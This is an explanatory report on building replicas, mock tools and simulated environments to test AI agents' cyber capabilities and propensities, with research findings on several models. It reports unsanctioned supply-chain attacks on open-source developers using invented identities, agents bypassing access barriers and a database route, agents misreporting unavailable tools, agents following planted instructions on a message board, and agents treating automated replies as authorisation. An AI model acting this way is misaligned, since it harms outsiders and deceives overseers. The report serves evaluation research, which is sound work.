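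Constantin dates GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs to 10–13 November 2026, a few days before OpenAI released the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated equipment fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, about two and a half times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few runs, the true success rates are somewhat uncertain, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, and the gap between it and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

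Thesis9 reports that the Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The change of range may partly explain this. The older ranges had planted routes, and a model that recognises the weaknesses a builder has planted has less need to do research.

Without a planted route, evaluators have no ready-made list of steps for scoring an unfinished run, and they do not know beforehand that a solution exists. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

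A real company would not necessarily have the weaknesses that a replica acquires by accident. The router mistake is fairly realistic, since real administrators make such mistakes too, and this one got past specialists who had spent five months on the network. The missing Windows protections are less realistic, because a company with ordinary laptops would not have to go without them to accommodate nested virtual machines. An accidental weakness is more realistic if the administrators of the real network might have introduced it for the same reason.

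Irregular's tests had no planted flaws either. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, yet the model solved the hardened Zero Energy in every completed run. The two results are probably compatible, because Irregular's challenges targeted individual pieces of software and hardware, whereas Zero Energy is a whole network. Even if each part of a network is well defended, an attacker needs only one combination of settings and accounts that works. "Hardened" can therefore mean different things in two tests, and a company should check which meaning applies before relying on either result.

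### The unintended foothold and the missing safeguards

The router mistake changed what Zero Energy tested by putting the models in much the same position as an attacker already inside the network, which AISI calls assumed compromise. The runs therefore support the claim that these models can take over a well-secured network from a foothold inside it, but not that they could have got in from outside. More runs would not have shown that either, because the models would have had the same advantage each time.

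The result is still useful. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed an attacker who had just gained initial access, and AISI limited its conclusion about The Last Ones in the same way. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test attackers who start outside the network and attackers who already have a foothold.

The NCSC responded the day AISI published the results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. Exposing less is sensible for other reasons, but Zero Energy offers little evidence for it, because the models did not have to break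 into the network from outside. The test is more relevant to security inside a network, such as what each account is allowed to do.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off because it wanted to know whether they could carry out the attack at all, and a refusal would have hidden the answer. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work, and that it offers a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller group of approved users, whom it monitors. The agent in AISI's test was closer to the restricted version than to the public one.

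Calder Freight, by contrast, should leave the safeguards on in its main test, because anyone who hijacked its maintenance agent would get the agent as the firm had installed it. A second test without them would show how much the firm depends on the agent's refusals, which a persistent hijacker might find a way around.

### Security controls

Security controls are automatic defences, such as antivirus software and operating-system features that block dangerous actions. A replica may have the right products installed but set only to report what they would block in the real firm. The transcript then shows crude tools succeeding at the first attempt, whereas working controls usually block some of an agent's tools and force it to change its approach. Before the test, an engineer can take a harmless file that antivirus products are designed to recognise, put it on a real machine and on its copy,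 and compare the results.

Builders sometimes turn a defence off on purpose. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. The testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines what a web page does. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular disclosed this, so readers know the model completed only part of an attack.

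The same reasoning applies to the missing Windows protections in Zero Energy. A reviewer could mark each action in the successful runs that the protections would have blocked. A run without any such action would probably have succeeded with the protections on. If every successful run depended on such an action, the result would be much weaker evidence about companies that use them.

Leaving security controls out of a replica can make an attack harder rather than easier, because security products can have weaknesses too. On the technology-company range, the monitoring system still had its default passwords, so a copy without it would have given the attacker one fewer way in.

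### People who respond

Nobody was watching Zero Energy's alerts, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once a security team started looking for it, or do lasting damage. RAND recommends that tests of attacking agents include active defenders, and experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues showed how large the defenders' effect can be.

A range without responders also hides differences in speed. Both Astra models had perfect scores, although the older one took almost three times as long. Suppose that a security team had an illustrative 5% chance in each hour of noticing and removing the intruder. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would have a 0.95^15.4, or about 45%, chance of finishing before the intruder was removed. For GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, the chance would be about 11%. A real team's chance of detection would vary with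 how much noise the agent made, but even a modest defence could reveal a difference between models that score the same on an undefended range.

Avoiding detection is also a separate skill that may not improve along with the others. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but on its evasion tasks it rose only from 51% to 52%. A range that nobody monitors tests the skills that improved but not evasion.

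The responders in a replica should be about as good as the real ones and work the same hours. In the test that CISA described, the organisation's defenders failed to notice the red team throughout the first phase. A replica with no responders would have been accurate for that phase, while one with an alert and skilful team would have made the network look safer than it was.

A builder who can't afford responders can leave the monitoring tools running and record the time of every alert. Afterwards, members of the real security team can mark the first alert they would have acted on and estimate how quickly they would have responded. This costs very little, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done once somebody began to block it. Calder Freight could use such a record to decide whether to pay for a night watch. If the first serious alert came at 7 pm and the agent reached the payroll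 database at 2 am, a person on duty would have had seven hours to stop it.

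## Filling the replica with data and everyday activity

Besides the right machines, accounts and firewalls, a copy of Calder Freight's network needs files, mail, customer and payroll records, passwords in the places staff really leave them, months of logs, and the traffic staff generate as they work.

An attacking agent searches the replica's files for passwords and for hints about where the valuable data is. It will find nothing if the disks are empty, and the search is trivial if a server's only document is a list of passwords. A defending agent has to tell attacks from ordinary work, which is easy if the replica contains only attacks. An assistant acts on the information it finds in the data. If Calder Freight's maintenance agent has to close the accounts of people who have left, its test should include an email in which a manager asks for one account to stay open until Friday.

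### Where the data can come from

| Source | Realism | Privacy risk | Typical artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked production data (real records with private details replaced) | High, except where the masking changed something | Moderate, because the remaining details may identify people | Broken links between records, gaps in text, passwords that open nothing |
| Sampled and altered data (a selection of real records, with some values changed) | Good for common cases, poor for rare ones | High for every record left unmasked | Orders without customers, totals that don't add up |
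| Data written by a language model | Fluent text, but documents may contradict one another | Low, unless the model worked from real documents | Mail that is too long and too tidy |
| Recorded and replayed traffic | High for the network and period recorded | High if the recording includes content | Traffic that continues regardless of what the agent does |
| Scripted users | Real software activity, but little variety | Very low | Regular habits, too little traffic, nobody who answers a question |

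Most replicas need more than one source of data and activity. Replayed traffic, for example, gives a defending agent something realistic to watch, but it doesn't respond to the agent's actions, so a recorded user keeps browsing even after the agent has disconnected that user's laptop.

Sampling can break more links between records than one might expect. If Calder Freight kept a random tenth of its customers and, separately, a random tenth of its deliveries, about nine in ten deliveries in the twin would belong to a customer missing from it. The engineers should choose the customers first and then keep all of those customers' deliveries.

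### How masking breaks the links between records

Suppose a driver called Maria Osei appears in Calder Freight's staff list, in its login records and in an email about her last day. If the masking program picks a new random name in each place, the replica will show three different people. The maintenance agent can no longer match the email to an account, so it leaves her account open or closes somebody else's. An engineer who doesn't know about the masking will blame the agent for the mistake.

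Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, measured what happens when an agent misses such a link. They presented one ransomware attack to two simple defending programs in several log formats. One format puts a program and the network connection it opened in separate rows that share only an identification number. Both defenders detected all five hostile steps, but the one that matched the rows identified the source of every step, while the other identified the source of only three. If masking had replaced the number differently in each row, no defender could have matched the rows.

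The remedy is to use the same replacement everywhere. Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) did this in *PHASE* with network addresses from several months of university traffic. They scrambled the addresses with a secret key, so each device kept a single false address and the researchers could follow it minute by minute. This weakens privacy somewhat. If a colleague recognises Maria Osei from one masked record, perhaps because she was the only driver on leave throughout March, the colleague can identify all her other records by the same false name.

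Free text is harder to mask than a table. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking left many messages short and incomplete in TWOS, a dataset recorded during a five-day contest between student teams. In one email about when a team's login would work, strings of random characters replace the start and end times, so an assistant couldn't use it to schedule anything.

The builder should replace each real password in the files with a new one that works on the matching account in the twin. This keeps the firm's working credentials out of the test system without removing what an attacker is looking for, as blanking out the passwords would. Most masking errors make an agent look less capable than it is, so an attack that fails in a masked twin may have failed more because of the masking than because of the firm's security.

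### Language models and scripts as staff

Yu and colleagues avoided masking by having language-model agents play the 20 invented employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution for a simulated month. Each agent had a role and a personality, planned its own day, attended meetings, and wrote mail and documents. Some also carried out one of 15 kinds of insider attack.

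Five security experts then rated extracts for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The invented companies averaged 4.20, close to TWOS at 4.25. CERT, an older dataset generated by rules, scored 1.78, mainly because its messages were meaningless strings of words. But CERT had believable working hours, whereas the students in TWOS were active around the clock because they were in a competition. A dataset recorded from real people can therefore be less realistic than a generated one for a test that depends on working hours.

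The experts judged short extracts, so their ratings can't show whether an email from the first week agrees with a file from the fourth. One email that Yu and colleagues reproduce lists possible obstacles to a project and a remedy for each, which is more thorough than most office mail. If every email were that thorough, an intruder would learn more from them than from a typical company's mail.

Scripted users require fewer resources. The simulated users of *ACTING* (2026), a platform that links cyber ranges, follow a prewritten timetable. Those in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) browse the web and open shared files at random intervals. Its attackers are built from the same software components as its users, so a defender is less likely to recognise them by quirks in their scripts. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*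 (2026) distinguishes human activity from normal operations and background noise. By that standard, a replica that simulates busy staff but not overnight backups still lacks some of the activity it needs.

Lamp and colleagues tested how human such scripts look. They trained three classifiers on the university traffic to distinguish people's computers from devices such as printers and thermostats, with 94% to 97% accuracy. They then ran a widely used script from MITRE, a US research organisation, on 14 virtual machines. Its average scores were between 0.24 and 0.31, where anything above 0.5 counts as human, partly because it exchanged too little data in mid-afternoon. When they added an hour's break after a random number of tasks, its scores rose on all three classifiers.

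These scores measure resemblance to computers at one university, and the researchers had removed the script's Windows tasks to run it on Linux. A builder who repeatedly adjusts the script to raise the score may also produce simulated users that fool only this classifier. Adding random variation is no substitute for real variety, since artificial noise rarely captures the complexity of a working environment, as Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*.

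Hicks and colleagues consider simulated users as important as simulated attackers for training a defender. The kind of user a test needs depends on what the agent reads. A defender that sees only connection records needs users who generate realistic traffic, even if their messages are nonsense. Calder Freight's propensity test needs a simulated user who writes sensible replies.

### The DARPA data, 1998 to 2003

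The standard example of artificial activity distorting a result dates from the late 1990s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network and raise an alarm when they detect an attack. Real traffic contains private mail and passwords, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic on a test network representing an Air Force base. It modeled the mix of traffic on that of a real base and launched attacks against a few machines.

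*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round. Eight sites took part, and the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, and the best four detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. Researchers elsewhere adopted the data because no other public collection was as large.

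In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh concentrated on the false alarms. Harmless traffic causes them, so the reported rates meant little unless the artificial traffic caused as many as real traffic would. The laboratory had published no evidence that it did, and McHugh gave reasons to doubt it, mostly from the 1998 round. Real internet traffic includes malformed packets and sudden floods caused by faulty software, which network researchers call "crud", and the laboratory did not seem to have included any. On four days that McHugh checked, the artificial traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. Scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, but they made up only about a fifth of the laboratory's roughly 300 attacks.

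McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results. McHugh's answer to whether it mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", which left the burden of proof with the evaluators.

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested the evaluation data with a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It read one byte from the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that had not appeared in training. The best version read the third of the four numbers in the sender's IP address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the top systems in 1999. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server, the same detector found no attacks.

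It had succeeded because the attack-free training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses. The real traffic contained 24,924, and almost half of them appeared in just one connection. An unfamiliar address usually meant an attack in the artificial data, but a real public web server constantly receives connections from new addresses.

Another artefact was in the packets' "time to live", a counter that each router reduces by one. In many attacks the counter was one lower than in ordinary traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the attacks on a different machine. A detector that used only this counter found 24 attacks and raised 4 false alarms. With real traffic mixed in, it found 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms.

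Mahoney and Chan repeated the comparison with serious detectors, including four of their own. They also judged whether the clue behind each detection had anything to do with the attack. The table gives the results at 100 false alarms.

| Detector | Attacks detected in artificial traffic | Of these, for a sound reason | Attacks detected in mixed traffic | Of these, for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
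| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Most of the unsound detections disappeared. Many sound ones did too, because real traffic contains many harmless oddities, so a detector reaches 100 false alarms sooner and has to be made less sensitive. The artificial traffic had therefore inflated the scores by supplying false clues and by making genuine ones too easy to spot.

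The real traffic came from one server, and Mahoney and Chan admit that their criteria for a sound reason were somewhat subjective, but neither limitation could account for the one-byte detector's results. Their remedy of mixing in real traffic helps only with the kinds of traffic in the recording. In 2009, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, still described the DARPA data as widely used, although its artefacts were well known by then.

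### Malware detectors outside the sandbox

Malware researchers have met the same problem more recently. They usually run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what each program does, and train detectors on the recordings. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three published detector designs on about a million recordings that an antivirus company had collected from real users' Windows computers in 2018. They set each detector to flag 1% of harmless programs.

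Such detectors find about 95% of malware in the sandbox. On real computers, the best one found about 17%, or about 49% when the researchers trained it on recordings from real computers instead. The 17% figure is inflated because the researchers chose the versions of each detector that did best on the test recordings. When they chose by sandbox results, as a developer without access to real computers would have to, the best design found only 8% to 14%.

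The sandbox causes only part of the fall. On real computers, other defences catch the easy cases before they reach this kind of detector. When Kaya and colleagues matched the sandbox test's mix of malware families to that on the real computers, detection dropped from 93% to 63% in the same environment. Many earlier studies had made the task even easier by leaving out programs on which antivirus products disagree. Leaving them out here raised the score of the detector trained on real computers from 49.5% to 66.9%.

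The rest of the fall, from 63% to 17%, came largely from differences in how programs behave. Recordings of the same software in one sandbox were nearly identical, while those from real computers varied widely. The launcher for the game platform Roblox, for instance, starts a game when somebody clicks on it. Nobody clicked in either sandbox, so a detector trained on sandbox recordings had no examples of the launcher starting a game.

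The researchers also found more than 100 misleading clues caused by how a particular sandbox was set up. In one sandbox, a file named after Spotify appeared only in recordings of malware, while on real computers it appeared only in recordings of harmless programs. Some malware shuts down when it recognises a sandbox, so the detectors learned to associate very short recordings with malware. That clue doesn't help on real computers, where the malware keeps running.

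Combining two sandboxes hardly helped, and special training methods raised the 17% only to 22%. The recordings are eight years old, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. But researchers still build detectors this way, as in *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), and sandboxes still differ from real machines. For example, they lack the traces of AI tools that *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) looked for.

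### The same detector where attacks are common and where they are rare

A detector that works equally well in both places can still be useful in the replica and useless on the real network, because attacks are much rarer there. What matters to the person who reads the alarms is precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. If b is the share of events that are hostile, d the share of hostile events that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake, then

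precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

This example assumes that the malware detectors' sandbox figures, d = 95% and f = 1%, hold everywhere. In the replica, 1 event in 10 is hostile, compared with 1 in 10,000 on the real network.

| Per million events | Replica | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile events | 100,000 | 100 |
| Hostile events detected | 95,000 | 95 |
| Harmless events | 900,000 | 999,900 |
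| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 91.3% | 0.94% |

About one alarm in eleven is false in the replica, but the real network produces 105 false alarms for every true one. A defending agent with permission to isolate machines there would spend nearly all its time disconnecting legitimate users.

Barbieri and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. They added harmless events that resembled the five hostile steps, such as an administrator's routine commands. The defender detected every hostile step each time, but its precision fell from 1.00 with none of these events to 0.62 with 3, 0.45 with 6 and 0.29 with 12.

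A builder can measure d and f in the replica and put the real network's b into the formula, so the replica doesn't need 10,000 harmless events for every hostile one. But a very small f is hard to measure. To keep 91% precision on the real network, the detector could flag only about 9 harmless events in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 330,000 independent harmless events without a false alarm. These events have to be as varied as real ones, so a script that repeats the same hundred actions 3,300 times would prove very little.

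Calder Freight could get this variety by running the detector on the real network for a few weeks without permission to act. Hostile events are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, and the staff could count the false alarms without launching any attacks.

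## Matching the tools, real or simulated

An agent reaches servers, mailboxes and payroll files only by sending requests through tools and reading the replies, so an error in a tool can distort a test as much as an error in the network behind it. Calder Freight's maintenance agent would close accounts through a program connected to the firm's directory. That program might have permission to close drivers' accounts but not managers'. When a request fails, it might return only an error code. A closed account might still work on another server for a few minutes, until the two servers synchronise. The agent's mail search might return only the first 50 matches, and if the message asking for one account to stay open until Friday is the 51st, the agent will close that account too early. In a twin whose search tool returns every match, the agent would find the message and pass the test.

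### Four ways to supply a tool

The table lists a builder's options from the most realistic to the least.

| What the agent uses | What it gets right | What it usually gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The real tool, set up as in production | Nearly everything | It can reach real people and systems, so builders restrict it, and it then refuses requests that it would normally carry out |
| A sandboxed instance (a separate installation of the same product) | How the software behaves | Factory settings, missing protections, permissions wider than in production |
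| A hand-written mock (a small program that returns prepared replies) | The requests that its author expected | Everything else; it seldom fails, never slows down and enforces no limits |
| A language model that writes the replies | The style of almost any tool | Consistency, facts, and whether an action would really have worked |

A sandboxed instance can mislead because it looks so much like the original. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a test in which OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit flaws in a browser. The model succeeded after 29 hours. Investigators then found that the tested build lacked some of the protections in the released version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. The first result was right about what the model could do, but it left out 12 of the 41 hours needed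 to attack the released browser. OpenAI could measure this error only because the model repeated the attack on the released version.

A less realistic tool may be quite good enough for a particular claim. OpenAI wanted to know whether a browsing agent would obey improper instructions that it came across in messages to other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the mock it used, a message board that existed only in the local browser's cache, with the messages already on it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. A real message board has many more features, but the test was about what an agent does after reading the messages. (OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are no guide to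 ordinary browsing.)

Builders can also mix the options. Calder Freight could use the real directory software for accounts, a mock for outgoing mail so that no message leaves the twin, and a language model to play the employee who answers access requests.

### Tools that refuse, fail or impose limits

A mock tool that always works can hide the behaviour that a propensity test is meant to detect, because much of that behaviour begins when something goes wrong. OpenAI ran tasks in which the environment presented a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the barrier and looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message.

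Overly wide permissions have a similar effect. In a simulation of its own engineers' work, OpenAI had Astra add fake users to a workspace for testing. The normal route rejected the request, so the model opened an administrative connection and wrote the users straight into the database. With wider permissions, the normal route would have worked, leaving Astra no barrier to bypass. Wide permissions therefore make an agent look better behaved in a propensity test and an attacker look more capable in a capability test.

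Replicating a tool's limits matters most when the agent being tested is an attacker. Many systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If a mock login page lacks that rule, the agent can try thousands of passwords, and the transcript may show a successful login when the real page would have locked the account after five attempts.

The instructions that come with the tools also affect the result. OpenAI normally gives its agents a policy on when they must ask for approval, for example before a purchase. It tested models in realistic workplace applications with and without this policy and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. The policy cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it, so a test that omits the policy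 exaggerates the difference between the two models.

### One attack in three log formats

A defending agent sees an attack mostly through logs, and different monitoring products record the same event differently. Barbieri and colleagues built ARENA, the source of the earlier example about masked records, to measure what happens when the logs change but the attack stays the same.

They began with a master list of eleven events. Five were the stages of a ransomware attack: a deceptive email that let the attacker in, a command in a Windows scripting tool, a search through files, a move to another machine, and contact with the attacker's server. Three were unrelated background events, and the other three were legitimate actions that resembled the attack closely enough that they triggered the same detection rules.

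They then wrote the list in three formats. In the Elastic format, each event is one document that holds the program, the machine and the network connection together. The Splunk format also keeps these facts together, but in a flat record with different field names. The osquery format splits a program and its connection into separate rows that share an identification number, so the eleven events take up sixteen rows.

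Two programs with fixed rules read each version. The simpler one, which Barbieri and colleagues call the reference agent, names whichever program appears in the same record as the suspicious event. The correlation agent also looks up the identification number and joins the rows. To score on tracing, an agent must name the program responsible, or the machine if no program was involved.

| Agent | Elastic: detected / traced | Splunk: detected / traced | osquery: detected / traced |
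|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.60 |
| Correlation agent | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (one run) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

With osquery, the reference agent still detected the move to another machine and the contact with the attacker's server, but it could not identify the program behind either. A defender would know an attack was under way but not which program to stop. A test that counted only detections would have given both agents a perfect score.

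Several checks support the explanation that the missing join caused the loss. An answer key traced all five stages in every format, so the osquery version did contain the evidence. Repeating the legitimate lookalikes made both agents raise more false alarms, but the reference agent's loss stayed at 0.40. The split format also made both agents read more records than the test's normal allowance of eleven. But when Barbieri and colleagues changed the allowance to eight and then to sixteen, the tracing scores did not change.

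### Holding the attack fixed and varying the rest

ARENA treats a defence test as a combination of five things: the attack, the environment, what the environment lets the defender observe, the defending agent, and the rules it must obey. ARENA keeps the attack and the rules fixed and varies the environment, which also changes the observations, whereas most cyber ranges vary the attack within one environment. For each ability, it subtracts the score in a reference environment from the score in the new one. The reference agent's change in tracing is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, while its change in detection is zero, a difference that a single combined score would have obscured.

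The builder chooses environments based on what is known about the attack. If a threat report establishes that an attack needs Windows accounts on a shared network, every version of the replica must have them. Threat reports rarely specify the monitoring product, the layout or the installed updates, so the builder can vary these, and each combination is a legitimate replica for the same attack.

ARENA also sorts failures by cause. An agent may write its report in the wrong form, name something the evidence does not support, read more than it is allowed to, or break a rule such as collecting evidence before isolating a production machine. If the agent misses a machine because the test never delivered the relevant part of the log, ARENA records a delivery limit rather than an agent error. This distinction is useful in other tests too, because a builder who confuses the two will try to improve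 the agent when the fault is in the tool.

The experiment is very small. Its two main agents always give the same output for the same input, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. Barbieri and colleagues gave only one agent the ability to join rows, so the result is closer to a demonstration of a mechanism than an estimate of how often defenders fail. All three versions came from one clean list, whereas real monitoring products also lose events, record them late and disagree about the time. A planned trial on a mobile phone network exists only as a specification.

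In the run with Claude Opus 4.8, the model stopped detecting four of the five stages, whereas the reference agent had lost only the link to the source. But this was a single run, without the checks that identified the cause for the simpler agents, so it is unclear whether the split rows confused the model or it failed for some other reason. The result still suggests that the ability to read text fluently will not by itself protect a language-model agent from a change of log format.

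A builder can copy the method with little effort. Calder Freight could record one attack in its twin, export the record in both the twin's format and that of its real monitoring product, and run the defending agent on each version. If the scores differ, results in the twin overstate or understate how well the agent would do at the firm, and the engineers know to examine the differences between the two formats.

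### When a language model writes the replies

In the simplest model-simulated environment, nothing stores the files, accounts or machines. The simulator has to infer the state of the network from the builder's description and the conversation so far. When the agent reopens a file, the simulator has to find the command that created it and reproduce the contents, whereas a real disk would return the stored data.

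Even rare slips add up. If each reply has a chance c of contradicting an earlier one, the chance of at least one contradiction in n replies is

1 − (1 − c)^n.

If c is 1%, for illustration, the chance of at least one contradiction is 26% over 30 replies and 95% over 300. The formula probably underestimates this chance, because c should rise as the history grows and there is more to contradict. Model simulation therefore suits short tests much better than long intrusions.

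Simulators also invent details. If the agent looks for a password store that the builder never described, the simulator may make one up because a firm of that kind would usually have one, perhaps with a working administrator password inside. The agent then has a route that doesn't exist in the target system, which makes the result of a capability test worthless. In a propensity test, the invented route may do little harm, or it may create a temptation that the builder did not intend.

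A simulator that reads the attacker's code instead of running it may let an attack succeed merely because it looks plausible. It may also return a standard error message for an attack that is sound but unfamiliar. So a completed attack in such an environment is good evidence that the agent tried, but not that it could have succeeded with real tools.

Builders reduce these problems by giving the simulator something fixed to work from. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system for auditing agents that work from a command line, uses a separate model to simulate the file system. ANCHOR can also prepare a workspace of ordinary emails, expense reports and meeting notes before the test begins. The auditing model extracts only the user's role, industry and daily tools from the scenario, and another model writes the files from that summary. Because the summary omits what the test is about, the model writing the files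 cannot leave hints in them. Adding this and two other realism tools raised a combined score for harm and risk from 82.1 to 85.9. The plainer environment apparently made the agent look slightly safer than it was, although the figures do not separate the three tools' effects.

OpenAI held much more fixed when it simulated its engineers' work with Codex, its coding agent. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept each real conversation up to the last turn, and had the tested model continue from there. A language model wrote the tools' replies and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to inform them. The simulator so started from a real state and had to keep it consistent for only one turn of the agent's work.

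To check realism, OpenAI showed a judging model the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Some of that gap may not come from the tools, since a mixture of other models had written the originals.

This approach is attractive because it can run many tasks. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A test of 200 tasks would most likely have found no such case for either model. An emulation that takes hours per run could hardly cover enough tasks to find them.

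### Petri and the simulated laboratory

Petri is an open-source tool that uses language models to audit another language model, called the target. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditor model sets up a scenario and simulates everything in it, including the user and the tools, and a judge model assesses what the target did. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor starts with a short instruction about the type of audit and then exchanges messages with the target, for up to 30 turns in that paper's experiments.

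The auditor looks for a behaviour and also writes the replies that may lead to it, so it can steer the conversation towards that behaviour. It can also normally roll the conversation back and try a different approach. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model ever does something, but it distorts estimates of how often the model does it. If each approach had a 5% chance of producing the behaviour, an auditor with ten tries would find it about 40% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism* switched rollbacks off for its measurements, so each audit had only one version of the conversation.

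*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports other ways in which Petri's scenarios were unconvincing. Without enough guidance, the auditor gave the target suspiciously convenient tools, wrote tool replies that seemed obviously fake, and played an unrealistic user. A tool that does exactly what a saboteur would need, and little else, is the same kind of artefact as a password on an otherwise empty desktop. AISI therefore built software on top of Petri that simulates a research assistant inside an AI company, modelled on Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) as Anthropic's own staff might use it.

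A simulated laboratory also needs believable code. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Kissane and colleagues gave auditors a library of codebases, the files that make up whole programs, and found that the scenarios became more realistic. Kirk and colleagues used similar material as one of several measures. Such code helps because the files in a working program are already consistent with one another, so the simulator can copy names and details that it would otherwise have to invent and keep track of.

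Such material may also change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* tested whether outside resources alter the rate of the behaviour being studied, and found that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. A rate measured before the auditor had the codebases therefore cannot safely be compared with one measured afterwards, even if the target model and the question are the same.

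AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in its simulated company and found no cases of the model sabotaging AI safety research without being told to, and very few of it refusing to help. The tests covered a narrow range of misbehaviour, so they are weak evidence about anything else.

### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated open-source projects

AISI also used Petri to test whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks on outsiders unprompted, which it could not have tested on live systems. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that a target relies on, instead of attacking the target itself. The test followed real incidents, including one in July 2026 in which, OpenAI notes, the agents had internet access without explicit rules for using it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated every action, so the agent could not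 reach any real project. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

The agent's task was a difficult security challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra targeted unrelated open-source projects. It wrote malicious contributions, invented identities to deceive the developers, and sometimes submitted harmless work first to gain their trust. The system card reports this behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the change in wording cut the rate by a factor of 30, a replica for a propensity test has to copy the real instructions word for word.

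How the agent could ask questions also mattered. Astra tried to get the user's permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead although it had received only automated messages. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, adds that the model treated such a message, which told it to use its best judgement, as authorisation. In effect, this simulated a human supervisor who never refused. That is a fair match for a system that runs overnight with automatic replies, but a poor one for an office where somebody would have refused. Calder Freight should find out what reply, if any, its agent would receive at two in the morning.

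### Why the later figure is 29.2%

The system card appeared on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its fuller results on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rate well over twice as high.

| | System card | AISI's later results |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task | Full supply-chain attacks |
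| Main rate for GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 29.2% |
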